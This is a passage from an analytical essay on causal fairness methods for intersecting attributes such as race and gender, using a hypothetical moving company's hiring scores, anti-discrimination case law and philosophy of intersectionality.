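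In one history, warehouses turned away only Black women, and the missed work lowered their average lifting ability by 2 points. Without this exclusion, women would lift 4 points less than men of the same race. In the other history, warehouses did not turn Black women away, but a training program that admitted only white women raised their average lifting ability by 2 points. Without the program, women would lift 6 points less than men of the same race. Both histories produce the same averages: 10 for white men, 8 for Black men, 6 for white women and 2 for Black women. If the aim is to remove the effect of racial treatment on lifting ability, the permitted gap between men and women should be 4 points in the first history and 6 in the second.

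So there can be a right baseline, but the analyst cannot find it from an equation that contains only gender and race. The analyst would have to add the exclusion or the training program to the causal graph as another mediator and remove its effect directly. That mediator would affect lifting ability, so one mediator would cause another, which Yang and colleagues list among the limits of their framework.

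Asking people which attribute explains how others treated them may not help much. Scheim, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing Intersectional Discrimination Measures for Health Disparities Research*, cite research showing that people who belong to several marginalized groups can be unsure. Letting respondents pick several attributes may only make their choices arbitrary, although some respondents say they can tell. The Intersectional Discrimination Index, a set of survey questions by members of the same team, therefore asks about mistreatment "because of who you are" without asking for the attribute. Scheim and colleagues planned to test this choice with 3,000 English-speaking respondents. A third would get no question about attributes, a third would name attributes for each question, and the rest would name them once for each of the index's three parts, which cover anticipated, day-to-day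 and major discrimination. A total across attributes may be enough for a health researcher who wants to know how much harm mistreatment does, but a company that accepts one attribute's effects and rejects the other's needs to separate them.

### Averaging over baselines

Yang and colleagues suggest another option, which is to compute each person's score under every possible baseline group and take the average. Let w be the total weight on the two Black baseline groups. The man in the example then has a lifting ability of 10 − 2w and the woman has 11 − 4w. For a man and a woman with equal errors, the gap is

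4 + 2w

This is the white baseline when w = 0 and the Black baseline when w = 1. The woman ranks higher if w is less than one half and the man if it is more, so averaging replaces the choice of a baseline with a choice of weights.

Equal weights for the four groups give w = 0.5 and a gap of 5. The man and woman tie at 9, so the company has to draw lots. This split would be wrong by a point in either of the two histories, though it may look like a fair compromise because it assigns one of the two joint points to race and the other to gender. The split also depends on how finely the analyst divides the population. If she splits white applicants into two ethnic groups with the same averages, and still weights all groups equally, w falls to one third and the woman ranks higher.

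Weighting the groups by their share of applicants avoids that problem, but then the man could overtake the woman just because more Black men applied. In Yang and colleagues' simulated moving company, 37 percent of applicants are Black, which would give a gap of 4.74 and put the woman first. In the arrest records they also analyze, 69 percent of people are Black. A pool of applicants with that mix would give a gap of 5.38 and put the man first.

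An attribute such as age has many more possible baselines. Yang and colleagues give the example of treating everyone as a 45-year-old Black woman. If the difference in lifting ability between men and women grows with age, and the company accepts the effect of gender but not of age, it has to choose either one age at which to measure the difference or a weight for each age.

A similar problem can occur with one attribute, when an analyst divides an indirect effect among several mediators. Berarducci and colleagues change the mediators one at a time from one group's values to the other's, and each mediator's share can depend on the order. They prove that the order makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of each other given the attribute and any confounders.

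### Different exposure and different effects

A joint effect on lifting ability is only one way a mediator can differ between groups. Jackson and VanderWeele (2019), in *Intersectional decomposition analysis with differential exposure, effects, and construct*, distinguish three such differences. Groups may have different amounts of the mediator, the same amount may affect them differently, or the mediator may exist only for some groups or mean something different for them. Yang and colleagues list this public health paper among the work closest to their own.

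The lifting example involves different exposure, since Black women have less of the ability that raises everyone's score. *The Extent, Range, and Nature of Quantitative Nutrition Research* describes a real case from Tanzania, where researchers asked people whether large land acquisitions had left them short of food. Men who had not migrated were more likely to say so than non-migrant women or migrants of either sex, but these differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for stresses from climate change. Rules about resolving mediators are designed for such differences. The company decides whether to keep or remove the difference. The baseline becomes a problem only when attributes jointly affect exposure and the company accepts one attribute's effect but not the other's.

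*How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* suggests that being called names could affect an upper-class white man differently from a racialized woman in a precarious position. The nutrition review includes a US study in which having poorer classmates in adolescence affected adult obesity differently depending on race, gender and parents' income.

The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Decomposing mental health inequities* compares ethnic minority women in the UK with the rest of the population and finds a gap of 1.83 points on a mental health scale. The main model attributes 85 percent of the gap to differences in characteristics, such as home ownership, and the other 15 percent to differences in how much those characteristics benefit each group. Under other specifications, the first share ranged from 38 to 86 percent. A company that wanted to remove only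 one part would make very different corrections depending on which model it used.

At the moving company, effects would differ if evaluators gave Black applicants only half a point for each point of lifting ability:

Y = X − 0.5RX − G − R

The baseline then matters even if lifting ability is resolving for both attributes. Suppose one man lifts 10 and has a score error of 0, while another lifts 8 and has a score error of +1.5. Their scores are 10 and 9.5 if everyone becomes a white man, but 4 and 4.5 if everyone becomes a Black man, so their order reverses. The order can also change when lifting ability is resolving for neither attribute, because a person's error in lifting ability counts fully under one baseline and half under the other.

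Different effects again raise the problem of assigning a joint part, this time between two paths from the same attribute. *Do Different Patterns of Employment Quality Contribute to Gender Health Inequities* examines whether job quality explains why women's health differs from men's, and divides the difference into three parts. The pure direct effect is the difference in health that would remain if women had jobs of the same quality as men. The pure indirect effect comes from the difference in job quality alone, and the mediated interaction is an extra part that appears when both the group and job quality change.

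We can do the same calculation for race, with white men as the reference group. White men lift 10 and score 10, while Black men lift 8 and score 3.

| Part of the racial gap | Points |
|---|---|
| Pure direct effect | −6 |
| Pure indirect effect | −2 |
| Mediated interaction | +1 |
| Total | −7 |

The interaction is positive because evaluators give Black men less credit for lifting, so lifting less also lowers their evaluations less. Berarducci and colleagues note that in linear models, the direct and indirect effects can be added to get the total. Here they add up to −8, which overstates the total reduction by one point.

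If lifting ability is resolving, the company should remove only the direct effect. A Black man who lifts 8 would have scored 8 if evaluators had treated him as white and his lifting ability had stayed the same, so his counterfactual score is 8. This correction removes a direct effect of 5 points, measured at his own lifting ability, and counts the interaction as part of the direct path. Adding back the 6 points in the table, which are measured at a white man's lifting ability, would raise his score to 9 instead.

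The distinction also affects what a company should do besides correcting scores. *Can nutrition-sensitive agriculture interventions address intersectional inequalities in women's diets?*, a study in Odisha, India, separates differences in how many women took part in a program from differences in how much they benefited, and adds a third component for the two together. More recruitment would help with differences in participation but might do little about differences in benefit. Similarly, a lifting class for Black applicants would earn them only half a point for each point of improvement unless the evaluators also changed.

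The equations in Yang and colleagues' ranking experiments don't allow the mediator's effect to differ between groups. They multiply sensitive attributes by each other but never by the mediator, so in the simulated moving company each point of lifting ability adds 0.8 to every applicant's score. Yang and colleagues say that richer data would allow more flexible equations. The experiments also avoid the earlier problem with the gender-only rule, because they always treat the mediator as resolving either for every attribute or for none.

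### Mediators that exist only for some groups

Catalyst's *Intersectionality When Identities Converge* (2020) gives the example of racialized sexual harassment of Black women, which does not divide cleanly into racial and gender discrimination. Suppose this harassment has driven some Black women out of warehouse jobs, and let H measure how much of it an applicant has faced.

To apply the gender-only rule to H, the company would need to know how much of this harassment a Black woman would have faced as a white woman. White women face sexual harassment too, but not this kind, so the analyst might record a zero. With a white baseline, H then becomes zero for everyone and its effect disappears from the scores, which seems right. With a Black baseline, the company would need to know how much of this harassment a particular white woman would have faced if she were Black. The abduction step normally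 recovers her individual error from the data, but it can't do so here because her recorded value would be zero whatever her error was.

(This differs from switch intersectionality, in which a causal process runs only in some groups but the variables it connects can have values for everyone.)

Giving H a separate status for each attribute also makes little sense. If no part of the harassment comes from gender alone, the company cannot accept the effect of gender while rejecting the effect of race. It has to accept or reject the whole effect, and ranking a woman lower because of harassment would be hard to defend. A merged category handles this case well, since being a Black woman is what exposes someone to the harassment. The argument for separate attributes is therefore weakest for the harms that Crenshaw said Black women suffer specifically as Black women.

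In *Incorporating intersectionality into quantitative research methods in public health*, Bauer and Scheim (2020) advise researchers to consider whether a possible cause is relevant and measurable for every combination of groups or only for some. Even a mediator that everyone has may mean different things for different groups. Scheim and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared groups using questions about racial discrimination that may not suit other kinds of discrimination, or even all racial groups. The first study of their own index had 2,583 participants, but only 50 were Black members of sexual or gender minorities, too few to check whether the questions worked equally well for them.

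Lifting ability could have the same problem. If the company tests applicants with a harness that fits women badly, a woman who scores 50 is stronger than a man who scores 50. The model would include the effect of the harness in the effect of gender on lifting ability. A company that accepted lifting ability as resolving for gender would therefore also accept the bias caused by the harness.

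## Why a mediator may be acceptable for one attribute and not for another

The rule that accepts lifting ability for gender and rejects it for race still needs a justification. Yang and colleagues allow such rules because of "nuances that may be necessary in intersectional problems", but they do not argue for this one in detail. An argument for it needs two premises:

1. A mediator can excuse a difference between groups only if the way the attribute produced that difference was neither unjust nor unlawful.
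2. Two attributes can affect the same mediator in different ways, and one of those ways may be unjust or unlawful while the other is not.

It follows that a mediator can fail to excuse a difference by race and still be able to excuse one by gender. (It also has to matter for the decision. Lifting ability would excuse nothing if the company were hiring a bookkeeper.)

The first premise is the controversial one, because the usual causal definitions do not include it. For Kilbertus and colleagues, a path from race to a decision is harmless if it passes through a resolving variable, whatever happened earlier on the path. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) applies the same reasoning to a hiring example where the sensitive attribute is political belief. An employer can justify a difference in hiring by applicants' records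 of community service, which the paper calls an explaining variable, but not by their home addresses, which it calls a proxy. If a path contains several mediators in a row, one explaining variable makes the whole path acceptable.

Suppose police stop Black drivers more often than white drivers, the stops lead to arrests, and a judge uses arrest records to decide whom to release before trial. If the number of arrests is an explaining variable, the judge can ignore how the police behaved. The first premise rules this out, since it is hard to see why an unjust difference should become harmless once it is recorded in a useful number. But if we accept the premise, we also have to decide how far back to look, because few human abilities have a history free of injustice.

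Yang and colleagues lean toward the first premise. They think the burden of proof should fall on anyone who assumes that the world is already less unfair, for example by using resolving variables. An employer would then have to defend treating lifting ability as a resolving variable separately for each attribute, and could succeed for one and fail for the other.

### Evidence on strength and on arrests

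The gender gap in strength is large and partly biological. Janssen, Heymsfield and colleagues measured 468 adults in 2000 and found that, on average, men had 33 kilograms of skeletal muscle and women had 21, with the biggest difference in the upper body. Training also has a large effect. In a US Army study that Harman and colleagues published in 1997, the share of women volunteers who could lift enough for the Army's heaviest class of jobs rose from 24 to 78 percent after 24 weeks of exercise. So if schools and employers have discouraged women from physical training, part of the gender gap in lifting ability would also fail the first premise.

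Prior arrests are a more realistic example than the hypothetical racial gap in lifting ability. Yang and colleagues use them as the mediator in their analysis of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They explain that treating arrests as non-resolving amounts to saying that arrests are subject to racial discrimination. This reason concerns only race, yet they treat arrests as non-resolving for gender too, so a semi-resolving rule would fit their reason better.

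Whether the racial gap in arrests comes from policing depends on the offense. The American Civil Liberties Union found that in 2010 Black Americans were 3.7 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although the two groups used it at similar rates. In a 2021 report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, Beck compared arrests for violent crime with victims' descriptions of their attackers. Among serious nonfatal crimes that victims had reported to the police, he found no statistically significant racial difference between the attackers and the people arrested. A count that combines drug and assault arrests therefore mixes a gap that comes largely from policing with one that does not, at least at the point of arrest.

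The gender gap in arrests looks more like a difference in conduct. Men account for roughly four fifths of arrests for violent crime in the United States, and victims describe a broadly similar share of attackers as men. For minor offenses, where officers have more discretion, leniency toward women may explain some of the gap.

An invented example shows what a semi-resolving rule would do if the racial gap came entirely from policing and the gender gap entirely from conduct.

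| Group | Average offenses | Arrests per offense | Average arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Black men | 8 | 0.75 | 6 |
| White women | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Black women | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |

With a white baseline, the gender-only rule gives both groups of men an average of 4 arrests and both groups of women an average of 2, in proportion to their offenses. The rule works less well for individuals. A Black man who has committed 12 offenses has 9 arrests, 3 more than the average for Black men. Yang and colleagues' equation for the mediator would add those 3 to white men's average of 4 and give him 7, but a white man with the same 12 offenses has 6. Biased policing multiplies arrests in this example, so the analyst should divide the Black man's arrests by 1.5 instead of subtracting 2.

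### Judging causes instead of attributes

A rule for the arrest example need not mention race or gender. A judge could accept differences in conduct and reject differences in policing. If the data included both, each would be a separate mediator with the same status for everyone. The moving company could likewise accept differences in body size and reject those that come from past exclusion. The two premises support this version more directly, since the first is about how a difference arose, not which attribute it follows. This version would also help women whom earlier employers had turned away from physical work, which the gender-only rule does not do.

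However, this version no longer needs separate attributes. Suppose the merged category A has one arrow into body size, which lowers women's lifting ability by 4 points, and another into past exclusion, which lowers Black applicants' lifting ability by 2. The company keeps each person's own value of A on the first arrow and uses "white man" on the second. A Black woman then gets a lifting ability of 6, the same as under the gender-only rule, although each arrow uses only her own value or the baseline value.

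Separate attributes are still useful when the data do not record these causes, as is usually the case. Race then has to stand in for past exclusion, and gender for body size. But race is a rough substitute, since the company would give 2 points to every Black applicant, including those no employer had ever turned away. The argument for letting a mediator's status differ by attribute is stronger if the standard itself depends on the attribute, so that the same cause is acceptable for one attribute and not for the other.

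### Two men who lift the same weight

The main objection to any such rule is that a mediator's relevance depends on the job, and a piano weighs the same whoever carries it. In the four-rule example, where lifting ability is 10 − 4G − 2R, suppose a white man and a Black man both lift 10. The model predicts 10 for the white man and 8 for the Black man, who therefore exceeds his prediction by 2 points. Under the gender-only rule, the company sets his lifting ability to 12 and ranks him above the white man, and even above a white man who lifts 11. A white woman who lifts 10 exceeds her prediction by 4 points but gets no extra credit, because the company accepts the effect of gender.

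One reply is to correct lifting ability only where the test mismeasures it. Perhaps Black applicants score 2 points lower because they have had less practice with straps and dollies, and will catch up after a month on the job. The two men are then not equally able, and the corrected score is the better prediction. Yang and colleagues' formula can express this if the whole racial gap is measurement error. If Black applicants will catch up by only 1 point, the formula still adds 2. The analyst would need another variable for ability after a month, which can't be derived from data on race, gender and test scores alone. The same reasoning would also require correcting women's scores if the test used a badly fitting harness, so the decision to correct would depend on measurement error rather than on whether the attribute is race or gender.

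This reply works better for arrests than for lifting. If police arrest Black people for conduct they ignore in white people, a Black person and a white person with the same number of arrests have not behaved in the same way, and the correction makes the comparison more equal.

Another possibility is to separate selection from compensation. The company could hire the people who lift most, after removing the evaluators' direct penalties, and someone else could compensate Black applicants for the strength they lost through exclusion, perhaps with free training. Treating lifting ability as resolving for both attributes gives the ranking. The difference between that score and the gender-only score gives the loss, which is 2 points for both Black men and Black women. The formula does not show who should provide the compensation. In this example earlier employers caused the loss, whereas General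 Motors had itself excluded Black women and later used their short service to choose whom to lay off.

American courts have sometimes compensated people by adjusting the mediator itself. In *Franks v. Bowman Transportation* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Black applicants a trucking company had illegally refused to hire could receive seniority from the date of their applications. Two drivers who had worked for the same number of years could then have different seniority, much like the two men who lift the same weight. But this remedy was for people the company had turned away, whereas Yang and colleagues' formula estimates an average effect of race and applies it to everyone in the group.

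Finally, the company could admit that it gives Black applicants a preference and defend this as positive action, which means favoring a disadvantaged group to make up for its disadvantage. The gender-only formula expresses this reply exactly. Yang and colleagues write that removing an attribute's effect through a mediator might amount to positive discrimination in the style of affirmative action.

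This defense faces serious legal obstacles. Title VII, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If the company measures lifting ability with a test and uses the scores to select people, the law appears to forbid the correction under any of the three replies, even if the correction would make the scores more accurate. A company that doubts its test would have to replace it with a better one for everybody.

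The Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans in 1979 and 1987. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, has rescinded its guidance on such plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. European Union law explicitly permits positive action within limits. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified women over better-qualified men.

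### Statutes with different rules for different attributes

Legislatures have already set different rules for different attributes. Under Title VII, an employer may hire on the basis of religion, sex or national origin where that attribute is "a bona fide occupational qualification reasonably necessary" to the business. The provision leaves out race and color, so a theater may insist on a woman for a part but cannot use this defense to insist on a white actor. The *Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967*, which protects workers aged 40 or over, contains a similar defense and adds another for decisions based on "reasonable factors other than age".

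In the European Union, a 2000 directive on race lets member states permit direct discrimination, apart from positive action, only where race is a genuine and determining occupational requirement. Another directive from the same year is much more permissive about age. It allows different treatment by age if this serves a legitimate aim, such as a labor market objective, by appropriate and necessary means.

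| Attribute | Defense for using the attribute itself, US | Defense for a neutral practice with unequal effects, US | Defense for using the attribute itself, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | None in the statute | Job related and consistent with business necessity | Occupational requirement |
| Sex | Occupational qualification | Job related and consistent with business necessity | Occupational requirement |
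| Age | Occupational qualification | Reasonable factor other than age | Occupational requirement, or another legitimate aim |

The occupational defenses concern the direct path from an attribute to a decision. They contradict Binkyte and colleagues' claim that a direct effect can never be justified, but they do not show that a mediator can be acceptable for one attribute and not for another. A neutral practice, such as a lifting test, is closer to a mediator, and Title VII has the same standard for such practices whether the attribute is race or sex.

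*Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) shows how different the two issues can be. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41 percent of women and less than 1 percent of men. The state argued that guards need strength. The Supreme Court rejected the requirement, noting that the state could test strength directly. It then allowed Alabama to exclude women, explicitly because of their sex, from some posts in its maximum-security prisons for men. Both rulings depended on what the job required, as they should under the equal-strength objection, and not on why women are smaller than men.

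The best legal example of a semi-resolving mediator comes from the age statute. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a Mississippi city had given proportionally larger raises to police officers with less than five years of service, who tended to be younger. The Supreme Court accepted the city's aim of matching salaries in nearby towns as a reasonable factor other than age. It added that an employer can meet this test, unlike the business necessity test, even if it could have reached its goal with less harm to the protected group.

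Suppose a moving company uses a timed lifting test on which women and workers over 50 both do badly, and a slightly slower test would be just as useful but exclude fewer people from both groups. The original test could be lawful with respect to age but unlawful with respect to sex. The difference between the two legal standards does not depend on how age or sex affects lifting speed, so a more detailed causal graph would not remove it.

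### Business necessity since 2025

Datta et al. and Yang et al. have the business necessity defense in mind when they discuss the moving company. A company that requires its staff to lift 100 pounds may exclude a disproportionate number of women, and Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that such a requirement is illegal unless business necessity justifies it. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

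Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that works as well and does less harm, but that the employer refuses to adopt.

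Federal enforcement has since largely stopped. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In response, the EEOC ordered staff in September 2025 to end disparate-impact investigations by the end of that month, the National Law Review reports. It also told them to close pending charges based solely on disparate impact and send the complainants notices of their right to sue. Under its revised enforcement plan, the agency also aims to minimize its use of the theory, according to Mondaq's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Releases Revised National Enforcement Plan*.

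The Justice Department has also reinterpreted the defense. In June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office argues that the EEOC's existing approach pressures employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2009. In the office's view, an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and background checks, aptitude tests and similar requirements should be presumed job related.

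If this reading prevails, the test for race and sex will be hardly stricter than the test for age, and the best legal example of a semi-resolving mediator will mostly disappear. The office also wants plaintiffs to prove that the employer's own practice, not external factors, caused the disparity, which goes against the first premise. Under that requirement, a moving company would probably not be liable for a racial gap in lifting ability that other employers had created, however unjustly.

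For example, the EEOC's 2012 guidance cautioned employers against relying on arrests and convictions, partly because an arrest does not prove that the person committed a crime. In October 2026 the commission voted 2 to 1 to rescind the guidance, with Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal dissenting, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The change took effect immediately, but the EEOC said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted because of the guidance. The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

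National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private lawsuits or claims under state law. Courts also do not have to follow the opinion. A rejected applicant can still sue the moving company over its lifting test, but has little hope of help from the federal government.

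### When each ground has its own excuse

Judging attributes separately can fail people who belong to two groups. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, was born in 1946 and had lived with his male partner for more than 30 years. The college's pension plan paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognize civil partnerships until January 2011, when Parris was 64, so he could not have met the condition.

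In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU Court of Justice considered sexual orientation and age separately. It found no discrimination by sexual orientation, because the age limit was the same for everyone and EU law had not obliged Ireland to recognize same-sex couples earlier. It found no discrimination by age, because the directive lets pension plans set age limits. The Court then held that combining the grounds creates "no new category of discrimination" if discrimination is not established on either ground alone. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Kokott, had recommended the opposite.

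Parris would have passed Crenshaw's "but for" test on either ground. A straight colleague of his age could have married in time, and a gay colleague under 60 in 2011 could still have entered a partnership. He lost because the Court had a separate excuse for each attribute. Yang and colleagues' formula can produce the same result. If a mediator is resolving for both attributes, the formula keeps the mediator's observed value, including any part of the disadvantage that comes only from the combination. Their framework has no way to accept the separate effects of two attributes while rejecting their joint effect.

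Some legislatures have since recognized combined grounds. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency covers pay discrimination based on sex together with another protected ground. California's SB 1137, in force since January 2025, amended the state's civil rights, education and employment laws to cover discrimination based on any combination of protected characteristics. A court applying SB 1137 could not dismiss a claim for the reason Wangelin gave in *DeGraffenreid*.

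A court can recognize discrimination based on a combination of attributes and still leave open which legal standard applies to it. After a Colorado casino laid off a number of women over 40, a federal appeals court ruled in *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020) that they could sue under Title VII for discrimination by sex and age together. Title VII requires an employer to justify a neutral practice by business necessity, whereas the age statute requires only a reasonable factor other than age.

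## Whether race and gender can be treated as separate causes

The moving company has to change a Black woman's race in its model, but not her gender, to give her the lifting ability of a white woman. Many writers on intersectionality doubt that this is possible because they think race and gender are inseparable. If they are right, a rule with different standards for race and gender conflicts with the theory it is meant to serve, and the merged category may represent Black women better because it doesn't separate the two. Those who insist that race and gender are separable face a different problem, since Crenshaw objected to treating a Black woman's situation as race plus gender.

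### What "inseparable" could mean

In *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality*, Bernstein rules out several meanings of the claim that race and gender are inseparable. People can think about them separately, since a Black woman can easily wonder what would have happened if she had not been a woman. A person can also be a woman without being Black. Everyone with a gender has some race, but no particular gender requires a particular race. Similarly, everything with a color has a shape, but a red thing can still be square.

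These concessions already help the company, because if they hold, it makes sense to say that a Black woman would be a white woman if only her race were different.

Bernstein then asks what happens to the categories "Black" and "woman" when they combine. They could disappear, like eggs baked into a cake, or remain, like beams in a house. If they disappeared, Black women would be neither Black nor women, and nobody could explain the obstacles they share with other women. Bernstein gives the example of the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie. Staff at a hotel in her Nigerian hometown stopped her on her way in, assuming that a Nigerian woman arriving alone must be a sex worker. Being Nigerian and being a woman each explain part of what happened to her, so both categories must remain when they combine.

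Bernstein accepts a drawback of this view, which is that the incident now has three overlapping causes: that Adichie is a Nigerian woman, that she is Nigerian, and that she is a woman. A causal model cannot include all three as independent variables, because being a Nigerian woman already entails the other two, so the analyst has to choose between the combined category and the two separate ones.

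### The whole before its parts

Bernstein herself proposes that an intersectional category explains its parts. Usually the parts of a description explain the whole, so that someone is a tall, curly-haired person because she is tall and has curly hair. Bernstein compares intersectional categories to a circle, whose two halves are only an arbitrary way of dividing it. Norms about Black women's hair, for example, are norms about Black women, and people learn something about race and about gender by studying those norms.

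This is an argument against separate arrows only if arrows in a causal model should start from whatever is explanatorily basic. The company would then draw a single arrow from the merged category to lifting ability. The earlier example of a joint effect, in which being Black lowered lifting ability by 2 points for men and 4 for women, fits this view quite well, because race has no single effect from which to build the four averages, while an analyst can derive both effects from the averages.

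But deriving them requires knowing which groups have the same gender, which Bernstein's view allows. We can ask what lies due north of a town even though the town isn't built out of its latitude and longitude. Bernstein keeps the causal roles of race and gender and grants that the most specific category is not always the most explanatory. So the priority of the whole counts against treating a Black woman's disadvantage as built from two pre-existing parts, but the company can still replace "Black woman" with "white woman" in the equation for lifting ability.

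### One causal structure behind several injustices

In *The Metaphysics of Injustice*, Dembroff goes further and denies that patriarchy and white supremacy are separate systems that sometimes interact. Social scientists usually suppose that they are, and Dembroff names Bright, Malinsky and Thompson's causal graphs as an example. If the systems interact, they must have separate causal structures, and someone could in principle intervene on one without altering the other. Dembroff argues that they can't be separated in this way because ideals of what men and women should be contain ideals about race, and ideals about race contain ideals about gender, so the same institutions and habits enforce both.

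Dembroff uses several cases to argue that the effects of gender can't be separated from those of race. When the South African runner Caster Semenya became famous, sportswriters questioned whether she was a woman. Dembroff argues that they were comparing her with a white, thin ideal of the female body. In Dembroff's view, even an employer who fires every woman on his staff has not produced a pure effect of gender, because the consequences for each woman depend on her savings, her citizenship and her chances of finding other work, all of which depend partly on race.

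Dembroff proposes instead that patriarchy and white supremacy overlap, so that one causal structure can be both. Similarly, making coffee by hand in the morning can be both a way of calming down and a way of waking up. These are different processes, but they do not combine to produce the cup of coffee, because the same movements make up both.

The philosopher Sally Haslanger concluded in 2020 that there is then only one unjust system. Dembroff thinks there are still several, which differ in the ideals they reproduce. Dembroff illustrates this with an example in which Daniel hands out treats at a dog park. Daniel likes large dogs and striped dogs best, but thinks large dogs without stripes look like bears.

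| Coat | Chance of a treat at 45 pounds | Chance of a treat at 20 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger striped | Extremely likely | Moderately likely |
| Black, brown and white | Extremely unlikely | Moderately unlikely |

Daniel's ideal size for a dog depends on its coat, and his ideal coat depends on its size. Even so, the best explanation of why one dog gets more than another depends on which dogs are compared. Size explains why a large striped dog gets more than a small striped one, and coat explains why it gets more than a large dog without stripes. Dembroff writes that, in the same way, white supremacy explains why misogynoir (misogyny directed at Black women) affects Black women and not white women, and patriarchy explains why it does not affect Black men.

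The table also shows a crossover interaction, since size helps striped dogs and hurts the others, and a regression with a product term would describe it well. Coat and size can be separate variables even though Daniel's ideals overlap, because a groomer could dye a dog's coat without changing its weight.

Structural causal models do not need two separate systems either. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) quote the philosopher James Woodward's criterion that each equation should represent a distinct mechanism. The equation for lifting ability, X = f_X(G, R) + ε_X, contains both gender and race, so the two arrows into X can belong to a single mechanism. Dembroff's argument therefore does not rule out separate arrows from a person's race and gender.

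It causes trouble later, when the company accepts one arrow's effect and rejects the other's. Suppose the average lifting abilities in the four-rule example arose as follows.

| Group | Body size | Exclusion from jobs | Ideal that white women are delicate | Harassment of Black women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Black men | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| White women | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 6 |
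| Black women | −3 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

In both racial groups, women lift 4 points less than men, so the interaction is zero and the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking. The company accepts the whole gap as an effect of gender. But one of the 4 points comes from an ideal about white women in one group and from the harassment of Black women in the other, so race helped cause that point in both. Additive averages therefore don't prove that race and gender work separately. The merged category has the same four averages, so it doesn't show race's role either. An analyst would need data on the ideal and the harassment to find it.

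### The modularity argument

In a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup to find out how people in New York treat a white man. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, uses the sketch to explain what is wrong with the usual causal definition of racial discrimination. This definition treats discrimination as the effect of changing someone's race while everything else about the person stays the same.

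Kohler-Hausmann does not think the common objection that nobody can change a person's race is decisive, since researchers can change a name on a resume much as Murphy changed his face. The deeper problem is that the definition reduces race to its signs. If slavery, colonization and segregation created racial categories, then skin color and names matter because of that history, and they affect how people interpret everything else about someone. Two people who differ "only" in race are then not otherwise identical. Kohler-Hausmann adds that "discrimination," like "cruel," both describes and condemns an action, so a causal test cannot identify discrimination without a moral account of what the action means.

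Hu and Kohler-Hausmann state the problem in terms of modularity, the requirement that one variable in a causal model can be changed without thereby changing the others. (A change may still spread along the arrows.) They use the Berkeley admissions example, whose standard model has two equations, one for department and one for admission:

D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

Here S is sex, D is the department and A is admission. To isolate the direct effect of sex, an analyst imagines everyone applying to the mathematics department and compares admissions with sex set to male and to female. This makes sense only if department choice is a separate effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what having that social status means. Having a child is what being a parent is, so it does not cause someone to become a parent. If pressure toward certain subjects is likewise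 part of what being a woman currently involves, the arrow from S to D does not represent a causal effect.

One proposal would replace causal diagrams with diagrams of what makes up a social group. These would help answer a different counterfactual question, which is how the group's social meaning would change if one of its features changed.

At the moving company, the most doubtful arrow in the causal diagram is the one from gender to lifting ability. Dembroff lists physical strength among the things people expect of men. If being strong is part of what it means socially to be a man, gender and lifting ability are not modular, and the company cannot treat lifting ability as a mediator. Judging each path separately does not avoid this problem, because methods based on path-specific effects still begin by switching race at the top of a diagram and only then sort its effects into fair and unfair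 ones (Phenomenal World, 2019).

So far the argument concerns one attribute and its supposed effects. It undermines the separation of race from gender only if each is also part of what makes up the other. Dembroff's claim that gender ideals contain racial ideals is a reason to believe this. Suppose that being a woman means something different for Black and white people. When the analyst changes R from 1 to 0 and leaves G at 1, the label "woman" stays the same but what it stands for changes.

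### Whether merging avoids the problem

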